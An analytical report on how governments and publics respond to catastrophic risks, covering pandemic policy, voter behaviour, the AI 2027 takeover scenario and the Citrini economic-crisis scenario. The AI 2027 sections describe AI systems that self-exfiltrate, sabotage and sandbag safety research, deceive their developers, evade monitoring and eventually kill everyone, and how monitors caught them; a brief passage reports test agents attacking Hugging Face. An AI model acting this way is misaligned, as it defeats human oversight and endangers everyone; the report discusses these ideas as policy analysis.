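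Rules on dangerous research took longer still. In gain-of-function experiments, scientists give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily between people, and a laboratory accident with such a virus could start a pandemic. Scientists still disagree about whether COVID began with a laboratory accident. The United States suspended funding for some gain-of-function experiments from 2014 to 2017. In *Headwinds and harm*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson complains that little happened there after COVID until the government issued a policy in 2024, which he considers rather weak.

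A much stricter policy followed on 28 July 2026. It prohibits seven categories of research, including work to revive the 1918 influenza virus (Wain-Hobson, *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*). The ban applies to federally funded research, and the government would need Congress to regulate privately funded work, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026, in Chinese). An independent board will review doubtful projects, and researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control, told reporters that the policy's vague wording might make it too lax or too strict. About half of the 40 projects the government had already suspended concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

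### Voters reward relief

Governments may prepare so little partly because voters don't reward them for it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal spending on natural disasters with the results of the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in more than 3,000 counties. They looked at how a county's vote changed when its share of the spending changed, controlling for national trends and lasting differences between counties.

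When spending on disaster relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points there. Each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood barriers and emergency planning, had no measurable effect on votes, although each dollar prevented an estimated $7 of damage by the next election and $15 in the long run. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

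A president who moved $27,000 from relief to preparedness would therefore prevent about $400,000 of damage and lose one vote. An extra dollar of preparedness probably prevents somewhat less damage than this implies, because governments tend to choose the most urgent projects first.

Voters may not be as short-sighted as the paper's title suggests. They responded only to relief that went directly to individuals, not to relief that funded things like clearing debris, so they may just like receiving money, or notice it more. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* reports that voters are more interested in preparedness than politicians think. But people may support preparedness when asked and still not vote on it. Pandemics differ from floods, but they give politicians much the same problem, because a government that prevents an outbreak can't point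 to the people it saved.

### Two readings for AI

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, use COVID as an example of a wasted warning. In *Will there be warning shots?*, written in August 2025 to accompany their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that even a small chance that risky research had killed millions of people should have been enough to ban it. A ban would have sacrificed little, since few scientists do such work and it has brought little benefit. But the research continued in most of the world. They think people might respond to an AI disaster just as weakly, or in a way that makes things worse.

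Soares and Yudkowsky also think the warning would probably come from a fairly weak AI system, because a superhuman one would leave no time to react. People could then draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might argue that they had to build better AI quickly to defend against the next one. Soares and Yudkowsky don't rule out a useful reaction. They note that American officials who already wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government used the September 2001 attacks as their opportunity, though Iraq had little to do with the attacks. Politicians who already wanted to stop the development of superhuman AI could use a smaller AI disaster in the same way.

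The American policy of July 2026 weakens their example a little. The government did eventually restrict the research, but it took more than six years to act, and the policy mainly covered research it funded. Their example also depends on the unconfirmed suspicion that an experiment caused the pandemic. A government that doubts this has less reason to ban such experiments, so an AI disaster with a clear cause could produce a stronger response. If investigators could not establish the cause of an AI disaster, the comparison with COVID would be close.

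People who expect society to cope with AI can point to the vaccines. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in early January 2020. An American company injected its first volunteer on 16 March, the day the Imperial report came out, and Britain approved a vaccine for general use on 2 December. Ferguson and colleagues had expected a vaccine to take at least 12 to 18 months. One later estimate is that vaccines prevented more than 14 million deaths in their first year of use.

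This speed depended on research done before the pandemic, including work on MERS that had shown scientists which part of the virus to copy and how to keep it stable. Governments also promised to buy doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Companies could test a vaccine by giving it to half of a large group of volunteers and comparing how many in each half fell ill. AI developers have no comparable test for a system that might behave well only while they are watching it. They may find better methods, perhaps with the help of AI, but COVID is stronger evidence that a crisis speeds up the use of existing knowledge than that it produces missing knowledge.

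### Who controls the exposure

People who stayed at home in March 2020 immediately became less likely to catch COVID, even if their neighbours ignored the danger. Because staying home protected them right away and didn't require a law, millions of people could react within days without anyone coordinating them.

People can protect themselves from some AI dangers in the same way. Parents can stop their children from using a harmful chatbot, and a company can disconnect an AI agent that deletes its files. But if a developer loses control of a powerful system, people who never used it are in as much danger as its customers. A customer who cancelled her subscription would lose the service and still face almost the same risk. Like the nursing-home residents, most of the public would depend on other people's actions for their safety.

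A large boycott could still reduce a developer's income and slow it down. But customers would have to give up a useful product mainly to benefit others, and before any local deaths had frightened them. Many people did make sacrifices for others during the pandemic, but Goolsbee and Syverson found that staying away from shops was closely linked to deaths nearby, which suggests that much of the change in behaviour came from people's fear for themselves and their families.

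Partial participation is also less useful against AI risk than against an epidemic. An epidemic shrinks if people cut their contacts by 58% on average, even if some change nothing, but one reckless AI developer may be enough to cause the catastrophe. Suppose five companies could each build a dangerous system, and each independently has a 90% chance of deciding not to. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If the danger grows gradually with the total amount of AI in use, partial restraint would help more, as it did with the virus.

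## AI 2027: how a scenario of AI takeover treats politics and public opinion

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known story of an AI catastrophe, describes month by month how AI systems might take over AI research, deceive the company that built them and eventually kill everyone. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario. In it, the company keeps its most dangerous system secret and uses it only for its own research, so people can't protect themselves by refusing to use it.

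People in AI 2027 react a good deal to AI, though the scenario at first looks like a case of sleepwalk bias. Voters turn against AI, an employee leaks a memo, Congress issues subpoenas, and the government takes a share of control over the company. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story by starting in the present and repeatedly asking what would happen next, scrapping and restarting it many times. They meant to include society's reaction, so critics have to show that they misjudged its strength or timing.

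### Reactions that come too late

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses each of its AI systems to help build the next. A multiplier describes how much this helps. At a multiplier of 3, a week of research improves the company's algorithms as much as three weeks would without AI. The multiplier rises quickly while governments and the public are still reacting to earlier systems:

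| Date in the story | Approximate multiplier | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | 3 | The US government demands better protection against spies |
| July 2027 | 10 | Rival companies ask for rules to slow OpenBrain down |
| August 2027 | 25 | The White House offers job training and unemployment insurance |
| October 2027 | 50 | A leak leads to subpoenas, foreign summits and government oversight |

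The first warning in *AI 2027* comes in January 2027, when OpenBrain's safety team finds that a system called Agent-2 could probably copy itself onto other computers and avoid detection. The company tells a few dozen officials but not the public. The officials care most about how well Agent-2 can hack. Someone suggests nationalising OpenBrain, but the President's advisers from the tech industry talk him out of it, and he settles for tighter security. Chinese spies steal Agent-2 before the new rules take effect.

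Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that a government will see powerful AI mainly as a weapon it must keep from its rivals. Better security is a sensible response to theft, but it doesn't change how the AI behaves. It also makes a later correction harder. In the scenario, new security clearance rules push out some employees who worry about safety, because the company fears they will talk to the press.

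In AI 2027, public anger grows but has little effect at first. About 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington in late 2026. By July 2027, only 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain and 60% disapprove. The White House knows that AI is unpopular, so it offers help to people who lose their jobs, points to the booming stock market and keeps racing China. This response is politically plausible, since American voters have rewarded disaster relief and ignored preparedness. It succeeds in the story partly because unemployment rises by only one percentage point in a year, and partly because people outside OpenBrain don't know what its best systems can do.

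In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues say they expect Congress and the courts to be too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed to stop OpenBrain. OpenBrain's rivals ask for regulation in July, but by then the company has the President's support. China, which is behind in AI, would like an arms-control treaty, but American diplomats aren't interested.

The reaction becomes much stronger in October. Researchers have found signs that the newest system, Agent-4, is sabotaging their safety work. Adding random noise to copies of it improves their performance on some safety tasks, as if the noise had disrupted an effort to do badly. The safety team wants to suspend Agent-4, but the company's leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and China is only two months behind. A whistleblower then leaks the team's memo to *The New York Times*. Within weeks,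 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and the White House puts officials on a joint committee that oversees the company.

In AI 2027, by the time people have noticed the danger, blamed AI for it and decided it is worth acting on, they have very little time left to find a measure that works. When AI makes algorithmic progress 50 times faster, a month's delay allows as much of it as about four years of ordinary research.

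### One committee, two endings

The scenario has two endings, which depend on how the oversight committee votes. In one, the committee votes six to four to keep using Agent-4 with extra training and monitoring. Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to it, which wins the government's trust and manages job losses so skilfully that people are happy to be replaced. Once there are enough robots to run the economy without people, the AI kills everyone with biological weapons.

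In the other ending, the committee votes six to four to slow down. OpenBrain cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share their thoughts and brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question the copies separately and catch them contradicting one another. The company shuts Agent-4 down and builds a less capable system whose reasoning people can read. To keep its lead over China, the government closes the AI projects of five other American companies and gives OpenBrain most of their computing power. Humans stay in control, though perhaps only a small committee of them.

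Only two of the committee's ten members change their votes between the two endings, so the scenario is less fatalistic than its reputation suggests. But the slowdown succeeds only because several other things have already gone right. The monitoring catches Agent-4, though Kokotajlo and colleagues think it very plausible that such scheming would go unnoticed. An employee then leaks the memo, and the government gives the committee enough authority to slow the company down.

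The slowdown ending also requires Agent-4 to let the slowdown happen. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, asked why a system that runs OpenBrain's network security would not see people discussing it and fight back. In *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* (2025), the AI Futures Project quotes Kokotajlo's reply that this is a good objection. He suggested that Agent-4 might be brilliant at research but poor at office politics, or that the committee might decide out of its sight. He also granted that the objection might just make the slowdown ending less plausible. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the fatal ending first because they thought it was the most likely course, and they don't recommend the slowdown as a plan.

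### How angry the public would be

The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained thought AI 2027 underestimated how upset people would be about AI systems that can hack on their own. The AI Futures Project replied that the most frightening abilities would stay secret, and that even problems many people worry about rarely come first in polls. Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, thought the scenario overestimated public concern. He expected people not to take AI seriously even after seeing very advanced systems, and AI companies to be more popular than in the story. The AI Futures Project answered that OpenAI's net approval was already −24 in 2025 and would probably fall further once people lost their jobs.

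Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued that AI progress tends to slow itself as AI becomes more important. Startups turn into cautious corporate suppliers, customers use computing power that would otherwise go to research, and the public pushes back. The AI Futures Project agreed that these effects matter but expected most of the dangerous progress to happen out of public view in about a year. It said investors could see private demonstrations in the meantime, and noted that the company Safe Superintelligence was worth $30 billion without ever having made a product.

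Leicht had anticipated this reply. He argued that the sums needed for chips, power and staff keep growing, so investors and governments will want to see successful products. His argument is stronger for the years before the secret phase than for the phase itself. Once a company has paid for its data centres, it can probably survive a year of bad publicity, but it has to build them first, and they are hard to hide. Data Center Watch, a research group, counted $64 billion of American data-centre projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. The scenario includes little such resistance.

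A reader called Yitzi wrote an alternative story in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay the dangerous phase into the 2030s. The AI Futures Project accepted that such shocks could happen and explained why it had left them out. Suppose a crash, a war and serious unrest each have an independent 30% chance of happening. A story that always follows the likelier outcome would include none of them, but the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, so some kind of delay is more likely than not. *AI 2027* shows the single course of events the project thought most likely, which is a reason to think it moves too fast.

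### Other countries and better defences

In AI 2027, European leaders, India, Israel, Russia and China all demand a pause in October 2027 but have no way to get one. Some real American allies have considerable leverage, however. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and most of those chips come from Taiwan. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments could threaten to stop deliveries. Because this would do little about chips OpenBrain had already installed, and the most dangerous months in the story are September to November, the allies would have to act at least a year earlier, when OpenBrain is still hiding its best systems from them. Britain has an agreement to test OpenBrain's models before deployment, but the company interprets "deployment" to exclude internal use.

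Several critics also doubted that China would stay behind. In a closer race, OpenBrain's committee would find it harder to accept a slowdown, since the United States could lose its lead during even a short pause. But if the United States weren't ahead, its government would have more reason to accept China's offer of a treaty.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected in July 2025 that the leading AI in the story gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly changes. A world with such advanced technology, he argued, could also filter viruses out of indoor air, detect new diseases early and make its computers much harder to hack. People could use their own AI systems to recognise manipulation. Buterin still favoured slower AI development, but he thought governments should put much more effort into defences and avoid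 giving one company or country an overwhelming lead.

Buterin is right that the scenario neglects defence, but the story contains part of an answer. By the time the AI releases its weapons, governments have put it in charge of much of their economy and armed forces, so it would probably run the air filters and disease monitoring too. His defences would help most if people built them before the takeover and kept them independent of the leading AI. Installing air filters in most of the world's buildings would also take years, even with a good design.

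### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published a very different forecast in the same month as *AI 2027*. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and organisations slowly learn to use them. Factory owners needed almost 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, though it assisted with at most 3.5% of working hours.

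Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption to give institutions time to adapt, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and they use self-driving cars as an example. In 2023, a car run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permit, and Cruise's owner later closed the robotaxi business, while Waymo, which had a better safety record, expanded. They therefore prefer policies that make society more resilient over drastic restrictions on AI development.

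This is a good argument about dangers that arise when many organisations use AI, but it doesn't help much against *AI 2027*, where only OpenBrain needs to adopt the dangerous system. An AI that does research inside its developer doesn't have to wait for hospitals or banks to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that companies have strong reasons to keep control of their systems, and that familiar methods such as monitoring and limits on what a program can access will often be enough.

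In July 2026, OpenAI agents that the company was still testing attacked Hugging Face, so slow adoption offered no protection when a leading developer failed to confine its own systems. The attack also gave people a visible warning without causing a catastrophe, which fits a world that has time to learn. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, which counts against the expectation that AI would add little to AI research. In the scenario, AI makes research 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI in early 2026, and twice as fast before Agent-2 appears. METR's estimate isn't directly comparable, because it compares one year's progress with the next. A doubling is also far below the multipliers of 10 or more that make the scenario dangerous, and Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim, that the transformation will take decades, can't be tested in 20 months.

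The two groups disagree less than their forecasts suggest. In a joint article in *Asterisk* magazine in November 2025, they agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until it can do nearly everything people can, and that it would stop being one if it reached that point within the next decade. They also agreed that a secret and rapid acceleration of AI research inside a company would be bad, and that governments should watch for one.

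### A forecast for Gallup's poll

In its reply to AI Explained, the AI Futures Project defended its forecast that only 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in a 2027 Gallup poll. It noted that climate change had recently received 1%, and doubted that people would worry more than four times as much about AI hackers. The 4% applies before the leak in the story, and the share reaches 20% in October 2027.

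Gallup's (2026) *Most Important Problem* table has no separate line for AI. The nearest category, "advancement of computers/technology", received 1% in April, August, September and October 2026, and rounded to zero in the other months from January to July.

Gallup usually interviews about 1,000 adults a month, so 1% is about ten people. If the true share had stayed at 0.4%, the poll result would still have rounded up to 1% in about 37% of months, but three months in a row only about 5% of the time. The autumn figures therefore suggest a real but tiny increase. For the forecast to come true, the number would have to rise to about 40 in 1,000.

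The category is an imperfect measure of worry about AI. It includes complaints about other technology, and it probably misses many people who worry about AI mainly because of their jobs, since they may answer "unemployment" or "the economy" instead. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of workers fear technology could make their jobs obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier. Gallup also counts multiple answers per person, so the shares add up to more than 130%.

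People who are asked to rank problems can worry about one without putting it first. In October 2026, voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran (Saad 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). When Gallup asked directly about AI, about 80% of Americans, including 79% of Republicans, wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security, while 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible. As with disaster preparedness, such support may not decide how people vote. In January, Blue Rose Research (2026) found that AI ranked 29th among 39 issues, although its importance had grown more in the past year than that of any other.

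Forecasters have become less sure that the public will soon make AI a priority. Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* (2025) concerns Gallup's figure for January 2028. The site's estimate was 19.3% in August 2025 and had fallen to 11.7% by July 2026. Even the lower estimate is well above the 4% that the AI Futures Project expected before the leak, which implies a stronger public reaction.

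AI 2027 has 20% of Americans naming AI as the country's most important problem, more than name any other. Reaching 20% would be a dramatic change but not an impossible one. In Gallup's polling, the share naming immigration rose from 10% in January 2026 to 20% in February, then fell to 11% by April. But 20% would not have put AI first in April 2026, when 28% named the government or poor leadership. Public attention can also fade as quickly as it grew, which matters if a law takes more than a few months to pass.

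### What readers did with the warning

Almost a million people visited the scenario's website in its first few weeks. In May 2025 the US vice president, J. D. Vance, told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the scenario and that he worried about AI. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause AI development if it became too dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause and Americans might end up at the mercy of Chinese AI. He hoped that Pope Leo could provide some moral leadership.

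His answer closely matches the White House's reasoning in the story. The scenario made a powerful politician think about the danger, but there is no good evidence that it changed what he did. It could even encourage a reader who fears China more than the AI to speed up AI development. By July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) described the Trump administration as having just come around to the idea of AI safety. That was after more than a year of other events, and nobody has separated the scenario's influence from theirs.

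Kokotajlo and colleagues say they hope the scenario in AI 2027 won't happen, so they would be glad if publishing it helped prevent it. But if 2027 passes without a takeover, that won't show that publishing it helped, because progress might just have been slower than in the scenario. They had begun to expect slower progress before any government changed its policy.

When *AI 2027* was published, its writers' median forecasts for the arrival of a superhuman AI programmer ranged from 2028 to 2030, although they considered 2027 or 2028 the most likely single year. A note added in July 2025 made the median a year and a half later. In early 2026 the writers graded their predictions for 2025 and found that the things they could measure had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the scenario's October 2027 leak would happen in early 2029, giving governments about 16 more months.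 METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that progress may have sped up since then.

The group also published its preferred policy in July 2026. *AI 2040: Plan A* describes a world that delays superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, until 2040. Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox summarise its main element as a deal between the United States and China, with checks on both sides, to ban runaway acceleration of AI research. Companies would also have to disclose everything except the trained models themselves, so that outsiders could check their safety work. This disclosure would address the secrecy that delays every reaction in *AI 2027*, where American diplomats turn down a similar treaty. Kokotajlo told Axios it was worth recommending what would actually be good even to an audience that is "probably not going to listen".

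## The Citrini scenario of a 2028 economic crisis

Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), an essay that alarmed investors in February 2026, describes how the American economy could collapse even if AI does what its owners want, because too few people would have wages to spend. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, an AI system deceives its makers. The Citrini essay takes the form of a memo from June 2028, when unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak. Citrini, a small investment research firm, wrote the essay with Alap Shah, who came up with the idea. They called it a scenario, not a prediction.

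The Citrini scenario also described the crisis as a feedback loop "with no natural brake". Economists responded by listing forces that could slow it. Prices and public money ought to be able to correct a slump, so the dispute is a fairly favourable test for people who think society would react in time.

### How the crisis feeds itself

In the scenario, the crisis starts with software companies. AI coding tools become so good that customers can copy the programs they rent, or at least threaten to. The software firm ServiceNow charges by the user, so when its customers lay off 15% of their staff, they cancel 15% of their licences. ServiceNow then lays off 15% of its own staff and spends the savings on AI.

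In the essay, companies buy more AI even as their sales fall, because it replaces a bigger expense, their staff. A company that used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Its AI budget has quadrupled, but its total costs are $15 million lower.

In the scenario, the people who lose their jobs find worse ones. A product manager who earned $180,000 a year now makes $45,000 driving for Uber, and people like her push down other drivers' pay. Because the top tenth of earners account for more than half of consumer spending, a 2% fall in office employment cuts spending on non-essentials by 3% to 4%, though savings hide the damage for a few months.

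The damage then spreads to lenders. Private credit funds, which lend to companies without going through banks, have put much of their $2.5 trillion into software firms whose customers no longer renew their contracts. Investors can't suddenly withdraw their money from these funds, but much of it comes from life insurers, and regulators make the insurers hold more capital against the bad loans. Markets crash in November 2027. By June 2028, homeowners in San Francisco and Seattle with excellent credit are falling behind on their mortgages.

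In *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, Chen (2026) used a formula, rather than records of actual defaults, to calculate how losing income would affect a borrower's risk of defaulting on a mortgage. A borrower whose income is 1.5 times her debt payments has about a 2% chance of defaulting in a year. A permanent 20% fall in her income raises that chance to 18%, and a permanent 30% fall raises it to 40%. Chen adds that a national mortgage crisis would require many borrowers to lose income at the same time and be unable to renegotiate their loans.

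The government in the essay understands the problem early but passes nothing that helps. Federal revenue is 12% below forecast, because most of it comes from taxes on people's earnings. Congress discusses payments to displaced workers, a tax on AI computing and a public share in AI profits, while the parties quarrel and an election approaches. Lower interest rates help lenders but don't give employers a reason to rehire displaced workers.

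### Computing costs and slow adoption

Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, replied within days with *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), which points out that AI needs chips and electricity. If companies try to replace office workers all at once, they will bid up the price of computing and keep human workers wherever AI has become more expensive, a price mechanism that World3 left out.

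How far computing prices must rise before companies rehire people depends on how much cheaper AI is to begin with. In the essay, the product manager cost $15,000 a month and AI does her work for $200, so computing would have to become 75 times as expensive before it made sense to hire her back. But the $200 is fictional, and a flat subscription may not cover the cost of an AI agent that works all day. If the true cost were $5,000 a month, computing prices would only have to triple.

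Citadel's later reports give reasons both to expect and to doubt that limited computing will protect work from automation. In April, Flight (2026) argued in *The Economics of Intelligence* that the computing a task needs grows with the square of its complexity, so a task twice as complex needs four times as much. That would protect long and difficult work. In August, Citadel Securities' *Elastic Expectations* noted the growing use of capable models that anyone can download, and showed that some computing cost less for delivery in six months than for immediate use. If the computing shortage eases, this work would be less protected.

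Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Citadel expected companies to adopt AI slowly. In early 2026 the share of Americans who used AI at work every day was roughly stable. The Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr cited a survey in which about 17% of US firms used AI at all, according to National Mortgage News' *Feds Barr outlines AI risks to finance labor market*. Annual budgets slow adoption even in the essay, where companies wait for their mid-year review to reconsider software contracts. The law slows adoption too, because, as Chen observes, lawyers need licences and financial advisers have legal duties to their clients.

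Slow adoption would make the job losses much easier to absorb, though it wouldn't prevent them. The United States has about 160 million jobs, and the essay counts half of them as office work. If AI eliminated a tenth of those 80 million jobs over ten years, about 67,000 would disappear each month. If it eliminated the same number over two years, about 333,000 would disappear each month. ETV Bharat's *US Unemployment Claims Tumble To 181,000, Lowest Since 1969* (2026) puts average job growth in 2026 at 86,000 a month, which would roughly offset the slower loss but only about a quarter of the faster one.

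### When spending falls and when it holds

Citadel's main economic argument is that money saved on wages stays in the economy. If firms pass the savings on, prices fall and everyone's income buys more. If they keep the savings as profit, owners can spend or invest the money and the government can tax it.

Suppose the workers in a small economy earn $100 a week and spend all of it on 100 units of goods at $1 each. AI then lets firms make the same 100 units for $90 in wages. The other $10 goes to the firms' owners and to the companies that sell them AI, who spend 30 cents of each extra dollar. If prices stay the same, total spending is $93 and seven units go unsold. If firms lower prices by 10%, the workers can buy all 100 units with their $90.

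| Change in prices | Government payment to workers | Total spending | Units people can buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $93.00 | 93 |
| −5% | None | $91.50 | 96 |
| −10% | None | $90.00 | 100 |
| None | $7.00, borrowed | $100.00 | 100 |
| −5% | $3.50, borrowed | $95.00 | 100 |

If the government taxes the owners and AI suppliers instead of borrowing, it has to transfer $5 in the last case, because they would have spent $1.50 of that money themselves. When goods go unsold and nobody makes up the difference, firms cut production and jobs, and spending falls further the next week.

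So lower prices can prevent the slump, but only if firms pass on nearly all of their savings. Chen lists reasons why lower prices might not be enough. Firms with little competition can keep the savings, households spend much of their money on things AI may not make cheaper, such as housing, and mortgage payments stay fixed in dollars. Even in the third row, the gains go to people who still have wages, and those who lost their jobs are no better off.

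Citadel also objected that output cannot boom while total demand collapses, because in the national accounts everything produced must have a buyer. This is a fair criticism of the essay's "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the statistics but never reaches ordinary people. It doesn't rule out a recession, though. Economists count unsold goods as investment by the firm that made them, so the accounts balance even when falling sales are about to lead to layoffs. In the essay's scenario, output is also shrinking by the first half of 2027.

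History supports part of each side's case. The economist Robert Allen calculated that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. He named the period Engels' pause, after Karl Marx's collaborator. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Allen thinks Britain and the United States have been in another such pause since the early 1970s. Workers can evidently wait two generations for their share of the gains from a new technology. But British demand did not collapse during the first pause, because factory owners invested much of their profit in more factories, which hired more people. An AI company that invests in data centres also employs builders and electricians, but a finished data centre employs far fewer people.

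### Why foresight doesn't stop the firms

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows why sensible managers may go ahead with layoffs even if mass layoffs destroy their firms' own customer base. Suppose ten similar firms each pay workers $100 for a job that AI can do for $80. A laid-off worker replaces 30% of her lost income, which leaves her with $70 less. She used to spend half her pay on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. The firm that replaced her saves $20 and bears only a tenth of the lost sales, $3.50, while its rivals bear the other $31.50. Every firm therefore does better by automating, whatever the rest do, but if each replaces one worker, each saves $20 and loses $35 in sales.

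The trap is less severe if AI is very cheap. At $30 a job, each firm would save $70 and lose $35, so the owners would be better off even if they all automated. In the full model, where each further job is harder to automate than the last, they would still automate more than is good for their own profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automation, equal to the loss each firm imposes on others, fully corrects this. In the example, the tax would be $31.50 a job. They also assume that owners spend none of their profits in the industry, which makes the problem look worse than it would be in a whole economy.

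### Two rescues

In the essay, a recession begins in early 2027, and Congress is still debating in June 2028. The United States acted faster in its last two crises.

The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, and 18 days later Congress approved up to $700 billion to rescue financial firms. A stimulus of $787 billion followed in February 2009, 14 months after the recession began. The Federal Reserve cut its interest rate from 5.25% to almost zero and bought mortgage securities. These measures stopped the panic, but unemployment still reached 10%, and the number of jobs did not return to its earlier peak until 2014. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the stimulus lowered unemployment in 2010 by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points.

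The response in 2020 was much larger and faster. Two weeks after President Trump declared a national emergency, he signed a $2.2 trillion relief law. In April, Americans' wages and salaries fell by about 8%, yet their after-tax income rose by more than 10%, because the government sent most adults $1,200 and added $600 a week to unemployment benefits. Homeowners with federally backed mortgages could postpone payments for up to a year. Unemployment fell from almost 15% in April 2020 to below 4% by the end of 2021. Inflation later reached 9%, partly because of the relief spending.

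A government can therefore replace lost wages within weeks if it wants to. Politicians have good reason to do so, since American voters reward relief that goes directly to individuals, and the essay's crisis peaks in an election year. The assumption that Congress would pass nothing with unemployment above 10% is probably the least realistic part of the story. Without a new law, however, laid-off professionals would get little help. California has long capped unemployment benefits at $450 a week, about 13% of what the product manager earned.

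Inflation would be less of an obstacle than in 2020, because the essay describes an economy with plenty of goods and too few buyers. In *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel*, Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook (2026) warns of a different problem, in which the economy keeps growing while AI puts people out of work. Lower interest rates would then add spending to an economy that already has enough, raising prices without helping the unemployed much. She thought education and training policy might work better. Barr likewise said that the central bank can counter a cyclical downturn but not a lasting change in the work employers need.

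Both earlier rescues could end when the economy recovered. If AI permanently lowered the demand for certain skills, the payments would have to continue while the tax revenue that funds them shrank. The federal government might collect $30 in income and payroll taxes on $100 of wages. If the same $100 became corporate profit, the government would collect at most $21 in corporate tax, though shareholders might pay more later. Congress could tax profits or computing more heavily, but that would require another law, which would be harder to pass than one sending out cheques.

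A successful rescue would also leave companies free to keep automating, because people with enough money to live on would have less reason to demand limits on AI. In *AI 2027*, the White House keeps the public quiet in this way. That would be welcome if mass unemployment were the only danger, but limits may also be needed to guard against AI's other dangers.

### Share prices after the essay

Citrini published the scenario on a Sunday. According to Linas's *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, the Dow Jones index fell by 821 points the next day, while DoorDash lost 6.6%, the investment firm KKR 9% and IBM nearly 13%. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the week's dip may have been the first partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman compared the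 dip to the panic over Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion.

The Dow fell by less than 2%. If investors changed only their estimate of the chance of a 38% crash, they raised it by at most about five percentage points. A lower share price also doesn't necessarily slow automation. In the essay, companies whose shares have halved cut staff and buy AI to protect their profits, so the market's reaction speeds up the spiral.

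### American jobs at the end of 2026

Nine months later, the American economy looked very different from the essay's. Employers added 165,000 jobs in October 2026, and unemployment had stayed between 4.1% and 4.3% since March, according to The Tribune's *US nonfarm payrolls rise by 165,000 in October* (2026). New claims for unemployment benefits fell to 181,000 in the last week of November, the lowest since 1969, though Thanksgiving makes that week's figure unreliable. The payroll company ADP counted 76,000 new private-sector jobs in November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

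Low jobless claims do not refute the scenario, because in it claims do not surge to 487,000 a week until the third quarter of 2027. Its predictions for earlier dates are already doing badly. Job openings should have fallen sharply by October 2026, but they had risen in September, according to *US labour market regains ground as job growth surges* (2026). The interest rate on ten-year government bonds should have been falling from 4.3% towards 3.2%, but on 3 December it was 5.08%, Carew reported in *US yields close to flat as investors await November jobs report*. Investors were worried about inflation and expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates.

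Office work is harder to judge. Government figures show that professional and business services gained an average of 15,000 jobs a month over the year before October, and 70,000 in October. But ADP found that employment in the same sector had declined during 2026. Some economists attributed part of the autumn's growth to federal spending and the midterm election campaigns.

American employers blamed AI for 121,401 of the job cuts they announced in the first ten months of 2026, about a fifth of the total, according to Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026). Only 1,265 of those came in October. Employers dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month, so the ten-month figure is small by comparison, and a company may prefer blaming AI to admitting that it hired too many people. A survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, is more informative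 because it includes firms that don't use AI. In 13 countries, 11% of firms that used AI had reduced their staff in the past year, compared with 12% of those that didn't.

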